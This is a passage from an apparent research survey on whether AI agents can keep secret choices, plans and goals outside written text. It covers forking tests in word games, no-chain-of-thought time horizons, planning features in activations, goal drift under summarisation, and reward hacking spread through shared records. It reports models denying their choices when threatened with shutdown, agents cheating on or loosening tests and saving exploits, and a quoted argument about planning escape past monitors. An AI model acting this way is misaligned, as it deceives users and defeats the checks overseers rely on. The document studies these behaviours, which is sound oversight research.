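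The timing of the split made little difference. The researchers repeated the hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B with splits after two, four, six and eight turns. The plain model passed 8 to 18 percent of the time, and the agent with a notepad passed 96 to 98 percent of the time.

### The remedy is also text

Both methods that worked store the secret as text. One keeps all the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt. The other gives the agent a private notepad, which a separate call to the model rewrites after every turn. In one hangman game, the notepad listed the guessed letters, the remaining lives and the secret word, "planet". The notepad usually stayed under 100 tokens, while the full reasoning was about ten times as long.

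Results were worse when the model itself decided when to update the notepad. In hangman, pass rates ranged from 12 to 78 percent across models.

The notepad is "private" only from the player, and whoever runs the agent can open it and read the word. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a free choice must pass through text, and in this case the text was easy to understand. But nobody had trained or asked these agents to hide anything from their operator, so the results do not show how an agent would write if it had a reason to hide something.

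Some newer products no longer fit the definition of a public-only agent. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out that OpenAI lets developers pass earlier reasoning back to the model, and that newer Claude models keep it by default. Gemini could have stayed with GALAXY if its reasoning had been kept, because it had written the word there. Keeping the reasoning would not help a model that claimed to have chosen a word but never wrote one down.

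### A host that never contradicts itself

The theorem does not imply that a host without a secret will contradict itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chatbot hosting twenty questions, a game in which the host thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The chatbot never settles on one object. Each answer rules some objects out, and the rest remain possible "in superposition". If the player gives up, the chatbot can name any object that fits its answers.

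Kocakir and Ugurdag worked this out for the game Bulls and Cows. The host thinks of a number with five different digits, and after each guess reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers. A host without a secret can respond to each guess by picking at random a number that fits all the earlier answers, answering as if it were the secret, and then forgetting it. Its answers never contradict each other, and they have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host who chose a number at random at the start. In simulations, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

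The forking test distinguishes these two hosts because a host without a secret makes a new choice in every branch. Suppose five candidates are left and it treats them as equally likely. It confirms the candidate it revealed with probability 1/5 and denies all of the other four with probability (4/5)⁴, so it passes about 8 percent of the time. Ordinary play cannot reveal the difference. In the twenty-questions part of the benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model loses if it contradicts itself, so the host without a secret would win every game.

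Playing this way is difficult because every answer has to be consistent with all the earlier ones. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, a host that ignored the earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79 percent of games by the fifth turn. A host that took them into account on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games.

ChatGPT's voice mode did much worse than that. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with it on 26 November 2026. It claimed each time to have chosen a number, and in every game it first contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, in four games it named one that contradicted most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten. Five games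 in one language on one account cannot give a precise failure rate, but the transcripts are public and the contradictions are easy to check.

A host without a secret can also cheat and stay consistent by always giving the answer that rules out the fewest numbers. This raised the average to 8.37 guesses. To prevent it, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having a program outside the model draw the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but the player can use it at the end to check that the number never changed.

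### Was there a choice to forget?

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep an unwritten choice. They asked 17 models, all now outdated, to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether it was 1, 2, and so on up to 10, with each question in a separate conversation and 200 trials per number. A model that has chosen a number and answers honestly says yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the ten frequencies of "yes" must add up to 1.

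For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, which means they almost always said no. No is the most likely answer to any single guess, but it cannot be right for all ten. A few models came close to 1, including a version of GPT-4o with 1.085. But a model that says yes to each question one time in ten also gets a sum of 1, so this does not show that they had chosen a number. That version of GPT-4o scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so its score near 1 was probably a coincidence.

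Their second test is weaker evidence. GPT-4o was told to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the model not having settled on an object. But when they told it at every step which object it had chosen, it still avoided contradictions in only 21 percent of games, or 27.5 percent when they also gave it the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

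A third test used a magic trick in which the model had to pick four secret numbers and rearrange them over several turns without writing them down. Reasoning models did far better than others, and one succeeded every time. However, the trick works for any four numbers, so a model can succeed without remembering anything by inventing the numbers when it gets the final question and writing out all the steps then.

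In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. They describe the secret number as an "unstated goal". After each turn, they asked the model in a separate branch which number it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns, and at least once in every conversation. The researchers had turned off random sampling for GPT-4o, so the growing conversation was the likely cause.

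Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that nothing drifted, because the models had never made a choice. Shkolnikov gave two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models spread their answers over the ten options. If the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and added the result to the conversation, its later answers favoured that option in about 99 percent of branches.

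This objection is convincing for a choice that differs from one run to the next. Luo and colleagues did find that the number a model would name changes as the conversation grows. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to keep its later answers close to its first one, the share of turns with a change fell from 37 to 14 percent, though the answer still changed at least once in 95 percent of conversations. The drop is the best result in favour of an unwritten choice, but it does not require hidden storage. The trained model may have learned to work out the same answer again from the list of numbers, as an agent with a fixed rule would.

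Activation measurements also suggest that models often settle on an answer late. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to answer from one of two conflicting sources. In Alibaba's Qwen, activations recorded while the model formed its answer showed almost perfectly which source it was following. Activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, gave a much weaker signal.

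An agent that writes its choice down may still deny it. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play twenty questions and state their chosen object in a separate field of every reply. The researchers then split the conversation and asked about a different object in each branch. Without a threat, no model denied all the candidates. When the prompt warned that the model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied all of them in 27 percent of games and Qwen3 235B in 42 percent, while GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this deception, but the models filled in the field again in each branch, so they could have switched to another object before answering. Comparing the object in the field with the answer below it in the full replies would show which happened.

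## Experiments on reasoning and planning without written steps

The chatbots that failed at hangman had mostly never chosen a word, so they had none to remember. But a model can often work out a plan from what it has just read, before it writes anything. Researchers have studied this by making models answer hard questions without writing out any steps, and by looking inside models for signs of words and sub-tasks that have not yet appeared in the text.

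### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

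*p*(*T*) = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *T*, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *T* = *H* the chance is one half, so *H* is called the 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the model's running time, so a model with a three-minute horizon may answer in a second.

In June 2026, Gould and colleagues published *Think Fast*, which applies this measure to models that are not allowed to write a chain of thought. It contains more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Most answers are a single token, so the model gets one pass through its layers and cannot write down an intermediate result.

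OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly once a year. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the researchers' median forecasts were more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The starting point for these forecasts was uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. That range spans about six doublings, or about six years of progress at the estimated rate.

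### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have reached the forecast for 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test on competition mathematics in which Astra had an unwritten horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

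*Think Fast* then tested Astra on 37 of its benchmarks, many of which were too easy. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, and a curve fitted to the 31 single-token benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the data could not set an upper limit. The paper therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. The paper's own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

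A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that the upper end of that interval comes from the assumption rather than from data. Judging by the existing results, Astra might well solve half of new problems in the two-to-four-hour range. The commenter preferred to say only that the horizon, if there is one, is probably above 8 minutes. This seems right. It is even doubtful that there is a single horizon, because Astra's horizon on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a task that involved monitoring another agent's actions.

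The raw scores need no curve, and they also show a large change:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (% correct) | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Predicting the result of a code test | 54 | 98 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

The jump in minutes is less dramatic than it sounds, for two reasons. First, on the same curve, Astra's horizon falls from 19 minutes at 50 percent reliability to only a minute and a half at 80 percent. Second, difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from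 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Astra's jump falls between 2 and 30 minutes, but the models in that analysis could write, so the finding may not hold for unwritten reasoning.

The team also tried adding meaningless text to the prompt. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions to compute in. On one benchmark about strategic scheming, however, adding ten counting tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

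### Counting steps instead of minutes

A problem that takes a person half an hour may involve a few difficult ideas or hundreds of easy steps. The number of steps matters more for the question of hidden plans, because a step that depends on the previous one cannot start until that one is finished.

LatentMathBench, a benchmark from September 2026, directly measures how many steps a model can compute without writing them down. Each problem is a program with four variables, which start at values such as *a* = 8 and *b* = 9. A long list of instructions like "b = b - d" then changes them one at a time. The model must give the final value of one variable as a single number, and the test discards any response that used reasoning tokens. The score is the number of steps at which the model is right half the time.

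Astra managed about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. But Astra could predict the result of some long programs without carrying out every step, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. Two revised versions of the benchmark therefore allow only operations that can produce any value. One consists entirely of swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's service blocked the same requests to Claude.

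These results cannot be converted into a number of layers. Swapping *a* with *b* and then *b* with *c* is a single rearrangement of three variables, and any two rearrangements combine into one. A model could in principle merge a thousand swaps in pairs, keep merging the results the same way, and finish in ten rounds. The benchmark may therefore partly measure how well a model has learned to work in parallel, which could help explain how Astra beats GPT-4 sevenfold when OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

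Chains of facts are harder to compress, since the model needs each fact to know what to look up next. Another informal test used an airport named after an inventor. The models had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions of the question identify the airport in different ways. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts.

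| The airport serves … | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| the capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| the capital farthest down the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

The last two versions differ only in whether the question names Ulm or describes it as Einstein's birth city. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, but its success rate fell by two thirds when it had to retrieve that fact first. Someone who knew all the facts would probably need less than two minutes to answer, far below Astra's supposed horizon of half an hour. The questions were newly written, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for Astra's lead over Sol. A plan is more like these questions than like a hard integral, because each step depends on what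 the previous one achieved.

### How much longer tasks get when a model may write

Models that can write and use tools handle far longer tasks. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, and its latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

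A work week is 2,400 minutes, so if Astra's horizon without writing is between 8 minutes and an hour, it can do tasks 40 to 300 times as long when it is allowed to write. The two horizons come from different tasks, and an agent on METR's tests can also run programs and see the results, so text doesn't account for all of the difference. The figures are also rough. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would still leave a wide gap.

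Before Astra, the gap was growing, because a length that doubles every 3.6 months increases tenfold in a year, while the unwritten horizon doubled. Astra is the first sign that unwritten reasoning might catch up a little, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

### Looking for a plan inside the model

Tests of this kind show that a model can reach an answer without writing out steps, but they don't show whether it looks ahead as it writes. To test that, researchers have to find activations that represent a later part of the text, change them, and see whether the text changes too.

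The best-known example is from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model had planned the rhyme or only looked for one when it reached the last word, the researchers broke its activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

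When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". So the plan affected the words leading up to the last one as well as the last word itself. It reached about seven words ahead, and it existed only because the first line had just ended and needed a rhyme.

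In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning only if it represents a later word in advance and that representation influences the words leading up to it. By this standard, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, improvised on the rhyming task where Claude had planned. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within the same answer.

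A model might also prepare for later words without planning them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two explanations for why activations at one word help to predict later ones. The model may compute something that is useful only for later words, which they call pre-caching. Or what it computes to predict the next word may also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs.

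"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tested whether models prepare for later words while processing earlier ones. In normal training, an error on a late word also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, which teaches the model to prepare. The experiment blocked that signal and measured how much worse the model became. Blocking it made a clear difference on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. On ordinary language, it made little difference for small models and more for larger ones. Even the larger models were tiny by current standards, so the results for ordinary text probably understate how much today's models prepare.

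Other evidence concerns planning further ahead but is weaker. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers on activations from the prompt, before the model began its answer. The classifiers could predict features of the whole response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and the choice of character in a story. This shows that the activations contained the information but does not show that the model used it. A request for a detailed proof makes a long answer likely, so a classifier could predict the length from the request alone.

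*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports a similar result for durations. Seven models from three families represent the time scale of a situation along a single direction in their activations, on a roughly logarithmic scale. Moving the activations along this direction changes the time scale the model works with. An agent could thus represent that its job will last three days without having a plan for it, and shifting that representation might make the agent more or less patient.

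For agents, the closest evidence comes from Sen Sharma and colleagues, who could read a model's next programming sub-task from its attention heads and switch the model to a different one. Their prompts listed all the sub-tasks, so the model only had to select the next item, not devise the list. No published experiment has found a plan of many steps that a model invented without writing it down and also shown that changing that plan alters what the model does much later.

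### Three minutes and three days

Suppose the agent in the running case has an unwritten horizon of three minutes, and its project would take a person three eight-hour working days. That is 1,440 minutes, or 480 three-minute pieces. If the agent had to do every piece in its activations, with an even chance of success on each and no way to check its work, its chance of finishing would be (1/2)⁴⁸⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

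If the agent writes down each result and tests it before going on, it still fails half the time, but it notices and tries again. Each piece then takes two attempts on average, and the whole project takes about 960. With a horizon of 19 minutes, there would be 76 pieces and about 152 attempts. Real projects do not divide so neatly, and no test catches every mistake, but the example shows how an agent that can work only briefly without written steps could still sustain a project for days. With a written record, the agent doesn't have to repeat finished work, and the damage from each failure is limited to one piece.

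Extending the fitted curve to this project would be a mistake. The curve that gives Astra a horizon of 19 minutes also predicts an 8 percent chance that it completes a 24-hour task without writing, even though the fit assumed that Astra fails every task of about that length. The curve is too shallow to fit both the easy benchmarks and the imaginary ones.

Even if models could solve much longer tasks without written steps, their activations would still not become a lasting memory. These tests measure how much a model can derive from a prompt that contains everything it needs. If an agent picks three settings at random on Monday and doesn't record them, it can't recover them by reasoning on Wednesday.

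Anything the agent works out in its activations lasts only as long as the context and its cache. The rhyme that Claude planned was available for the rest of the line because later positions could attend to the line break. Once the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, the next call has to find the plan in the summary or work it out again. OpenAI acknowledges that this loses details, such as why an attempted fix did not work. In Codex, Astra can now keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, which gives the agent more memory, but still only as text.

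If a model can plan further ahead without writing, longer plans can last without appearing in any file, because each call can derive them again. Readers of the Astra estimates disagreed about how much harm this could do. One argued that in four minutes a person could consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help them find out how, and that a model could do this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that even 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan far ahead or evade good monitors, if AI companies are moderately competent.

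The first reader is right that an agent can repeat such a thought, but repetition adds less than it seems to. A thousand four-minute calls are not equivalent to 67 hours of continuous thought, because each call starts from the same text. A later call needs something that an earlier one left in the notes or code to get further than the first call did.

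## Experiments on goals carried by long contexts, summaries and notes

A later call can build only on the text that earlier calls left behind. Researchers have studied how much text is enough by deleting most of what a model writes and letting it continue from the rest. To study what happens when the text is wrong, they have given agents summaries, histories and records that lead away from the goal.

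### Reasoning from the last few pages

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. When a chunk is full, the program deletes all but its last 4,000 tokens, puts the original question in front of them and lets the model write 4,000 more. After five chunks the model has written 24,000 tokens, but it never had more than 8,000 of them in its context. The program clears the key-value cache at each boundary and recomputes it from the surviving text, so information from deleted text can't carry over through old activations. It did carry over that way in the models that Kontonis and colleagues trained.

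On competition mathematics, this model matched or beat one that kept all 24,000 tokens in view. A model that had to stop after 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower, so the longer reasoning helped even though most of it was out of view by the end. When the models reasoned past their training length, the chunked one kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary one soon levelled off.

The surviving text is the end of what the model wrote, not a summary, so the model has to restate any result it still needs before the next cut. Larger models mostly do this without special training. With 16,000-token chunks, GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 problems from a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 159 when it kept all its reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that models picked this up from human writing, in which people spell out the results they are about to use.

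Crosswords are harder because the model has to keep track of every word it has already found. GPT-OSS and a Qwen model did about as well with chunks as without on 7-by-7 grids, but did worse with chunks on 14-by-14 grids. Cutting the chunks to 2,000 tokens also lowered the small model's mathematics scores, as expected from the theorems on controllers with too few bits.

As the one exception to its deletions, the program permanently attaches the first hundred tokens of the first chunk to the question, because they may contain the model's plan.

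### A thousand tokens for a document of any length

In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, it writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one. At the end, it answers a question using only the question and the memory. Training rewarded only the final answer, so the model had to learn by trial and error what to keep.

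The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way and for two ordinary models of the same size that received the document as one long input.

| Model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 80 | 81 | 76 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75 | 45 | 2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, extended to 1 million tokens | 60 | 50 | 0 | – |

For the longest documents, the model rewrote its memory about 700 times and gave 88 percent as many correct answers as for the shortest. In a separate test on documents of up to 448,000 tokens, it did almost equally well whether the evidence came early or late. Training was needed to keep accuracy from falling substantially as the documents grew. An untrained model that followed the same procedure had that decline, although it still beat the ordinary models.

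In both designs the program controls when text is deleted. Liu and colleagues trained the StateLM models to control this themselves. With the same 32,000-token window as MemAgent, the 14-billion-parameter StateLM scored about five points higher on questions about novels and about past chats. StateLM did much better than ordinary models on difficult research questions, but it used a 128,000-token window for these, so that result is not evidence that a small memory is enough.

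Small models used the tools poorly without special training. When Liu and colleagues gave ordinary Qwen models the same tools and detailed instructions, the best one answered at most 30 percent of the questions about long documents correctly, often because it failed to delete text in time and its context overflowed. A much larger Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 55 percent on the research questions without special training. This was slightly more than the best StateLM model scored, but the larger model's context window was twice as large.

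These experiments are good evidence that a few thousand tokens can preserve progress across hundreds of steps. They provide little evidence about whether those tokens can also preserve the goal, because the program supplies the question again in every call. The agent in the running case has the same advantage as long as the harness keeps loading CLAUDE.md.

### What three summaries lose

A goal is less secure if it appears only once in a conversation. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, mentioning each one once, in passing. For example, the project had to use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, and the program had to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. Claude then summarised the conversation, more work followed, and Claude summarised the summary, for three rounds in total. The table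 gives averages over five runs.

| Summaries | Compression | Kept (%) | Partly kept (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 9× | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Two | 17× | 62 | 1 | 37 |
| Three | 31× | 46 | 1 | 53 |

Zahn and Chana call this goal drift and stress that it is silent. The model kept working with no sign of doubt and used the ordinary default wherever it had lost a constraint. In another of their experiments, by contrast, Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a short summary and then answered questions about them. It got 40 percent right and replied to the other 60 percent that it did not have the information. A direct question about a missing fact exposes the gap, but a request to write code contains nothing to indicate that a special rule ever existed.

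The experiment's design partly explains the return to defaults. All 20 constraints differ from what a programmer would normally choose, so when the model forgets one, it reverts to the default. The model would still follow a constraint that matched the default after any number of summaries, because its weights would supply it. The experiment therefore measures how well text preserves goals that aren't already in the weights.

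The compression was also severe. If the ratios refer to the original 23,000-character conversation, the third summary was only about 740 characters long. That allows 37 characters per constraint if the summary includes nothing else about the project. MemAgent's 1,024-token memory would hold several times as much text.

Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile. In a comparison of four models on drug facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly after fivefold compression, although it had answered 40 percent correctly after 37-fold compression in the main experiment. GPT-5.4 answered none correctly after twofold compression but 20 percent after fivefold. The comparison did not include the constraints, so the figures in the table come from Claude alone.

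Zahn and Chana also have a stake in the outcome, since they propose a rival memory system called Knowledge Objects. It stores each fact in a database as a separate entry with a subject, a property and a value. In their test, it kept all 20 constraints. These entries are still text that a later call reads, so the comparison is evidence against repeated summarising, not against text memory in general. A database helps only if something prompts the agent to look up the constraint.

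MemAgent can rewrite its memory 700 times and lose little, whereas three summaries are enough to lose half the constraints. Training and space explain some of the difference. The more basic reason is that MemAgent has the question while it reads, so it can select the relevant facts, while someone summarising a project has to guess which facts will matter.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, point out that such errors accumulate because each version of the memory builds on the last. They propose checking every update against a fixed source before the agent stores it. In the running case, CLAUDE.md could be that source. Claude Code rereads the file after a compaction, so the 0.1 percent target is not gradually lost, but a restriction that the user mentions only in conversation has no such protection.

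### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A goal can also lose influence while its text is still in the prompt. In 2025 Arike and colleagues built a simulation in which an agent manages an investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no investment serves both goals. The agent also receives emails and news stories that push it towards the other goal. Several models drifted from their assigned goal, and the researchers concluded that the main cause was the models' tendency to continue patterns already in the context.

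Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using ten runs per condition. They measured drift at each step as

½ − ½ · (*A* − *M*)/*T*

where *A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and *T* is the total. A fund with 70 percent in the right stocks and 30 percent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3.

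Under direct pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no goal drift for all 30 steps. The researchers then had other models continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the profit goal, while the system prompt still stated that goal. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the history unchanged.

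| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After the goal in the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the stated goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Mostly adopted the new goal |
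| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Adopted the drift and added to it | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift and added to it | Kept the old goal |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept the old goal after the prompt changed. So neither resistance to pressure nor obedience to the system prompt predicted resistance to a bad history. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. All these models are at least a year old, so the pattern is more informative than the rates.

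Some of what the score counts as drift may be a failure to undo earlier choices rather than a loss of the goal. In a third experiment, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 steps, after which the goal was supposed to switch to profit. Ten steps after the switch was due, another model took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently got its drift down to zero. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. When they tried a prompt that did not explicitly include stocks already held, GPT-5-mini struggled too. A coding agent with the right goal might similarly leave a loosened test alone because it was already there when the agent took over.

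The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room. The prompt told agents to see insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths gave them reasons to treat the sickest first. After taking over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still deviated noticeably from the prompt's instruction. The models may have recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

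### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether text can pass on a way of working, not only a goal. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test. They could honestly report the test or submit correct code that failed it. They cheated if they wrote code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

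In teams, the agents shared a file listing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #4*, 2026). In an experiment where a reviewing model rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated.

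Newsroom America reports that the cheating rate in networks of 256 agents also rose over successive rounds, from 11 to 30 percent, after the experimenter planted a cheat, though warnings from honest agents limited the spread.

A single sentence can have a similar effect. In the first round, before the agents had anything to copy, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a line in the team instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. Some of them may have taken it as a statement of the task's real goal, despite the explicit ban.

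Results differed widely between models. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 trials and pointed out the faulty test every time. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5 percent, but no run removed it either. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code. This fits the effect of the sentence about acceptance. But the choice of model may explain Mawer's result just as well, since Opus 5.5 resisted even accepted cheats.

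Similar things have happened outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to fool a proof checker and saved the method in its memory for future runs.

### Does the text hold the goal or disturb it?

These results allow two interpretations. The goal may be stored in the text, so an agent that loses the text loses the goal. Or the goal may be stored in the weights and only disrupted by the text, so it returns once the disruptive text is gone. The difference matters to anyone overseeing an agent, because cleaning up the notes would remove a bad goal only in the first case.

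The constraints that Zahn and Chana tested fit the first interpretation. When the text stating a constraint disappeared, the model stopped following it and did whatever its weights made most likely.

Inherited drift is a conflict between two pieces of text, because the goal the agent departs from was also text. Each model would have pursued profit or low emissions depending on one paragraph in its prompt, and the experiment set that paragraph against the history. When the prompt changed halfway through, GPT-5.1 followed the prompt and Qwen3-235B followed the history.

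A general tendency to continue what the history contains explains Qwen's behaviour in both experiments better than a preference for profit in its weights. When the goal changed from profit to emissions, either could have produced the result. But in the experiment with the temporary goal, Qwen itself ran the fund from the start and had to switch from emissions to profit, and it again had trouble leaving the earlier goal behind.

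The cheating experiments don't fit either interpretation neatly. The record raised the cheating rate from 4 to 94 percent, but the same kind of record had no effect on Opus 5.5. The text brought out behaviour that only some models' weights make easy. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests something similar about agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mainly have justified what they were inclined to do.

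### Deleting the notes

A more direct test would delete or replace an agent's notes and check whether the goal returns. Suppose the agent in the running case has begun to loosen failing tests by Tuesday evening. An experimenter copies the whole machine and continues the work in several branches, each with an empty context and a new cache:

- In one branch, everything stays as it was.
- In another, the changelog is gone but the code remains.
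- In another, the experimenter replaces the changelog with one of similar length from an agent that never loosened a test.
- In the last, the code also goes back to its state before the first loosened test.

The experimenter then runs each branch many times and counts how often the agent loosens another test.

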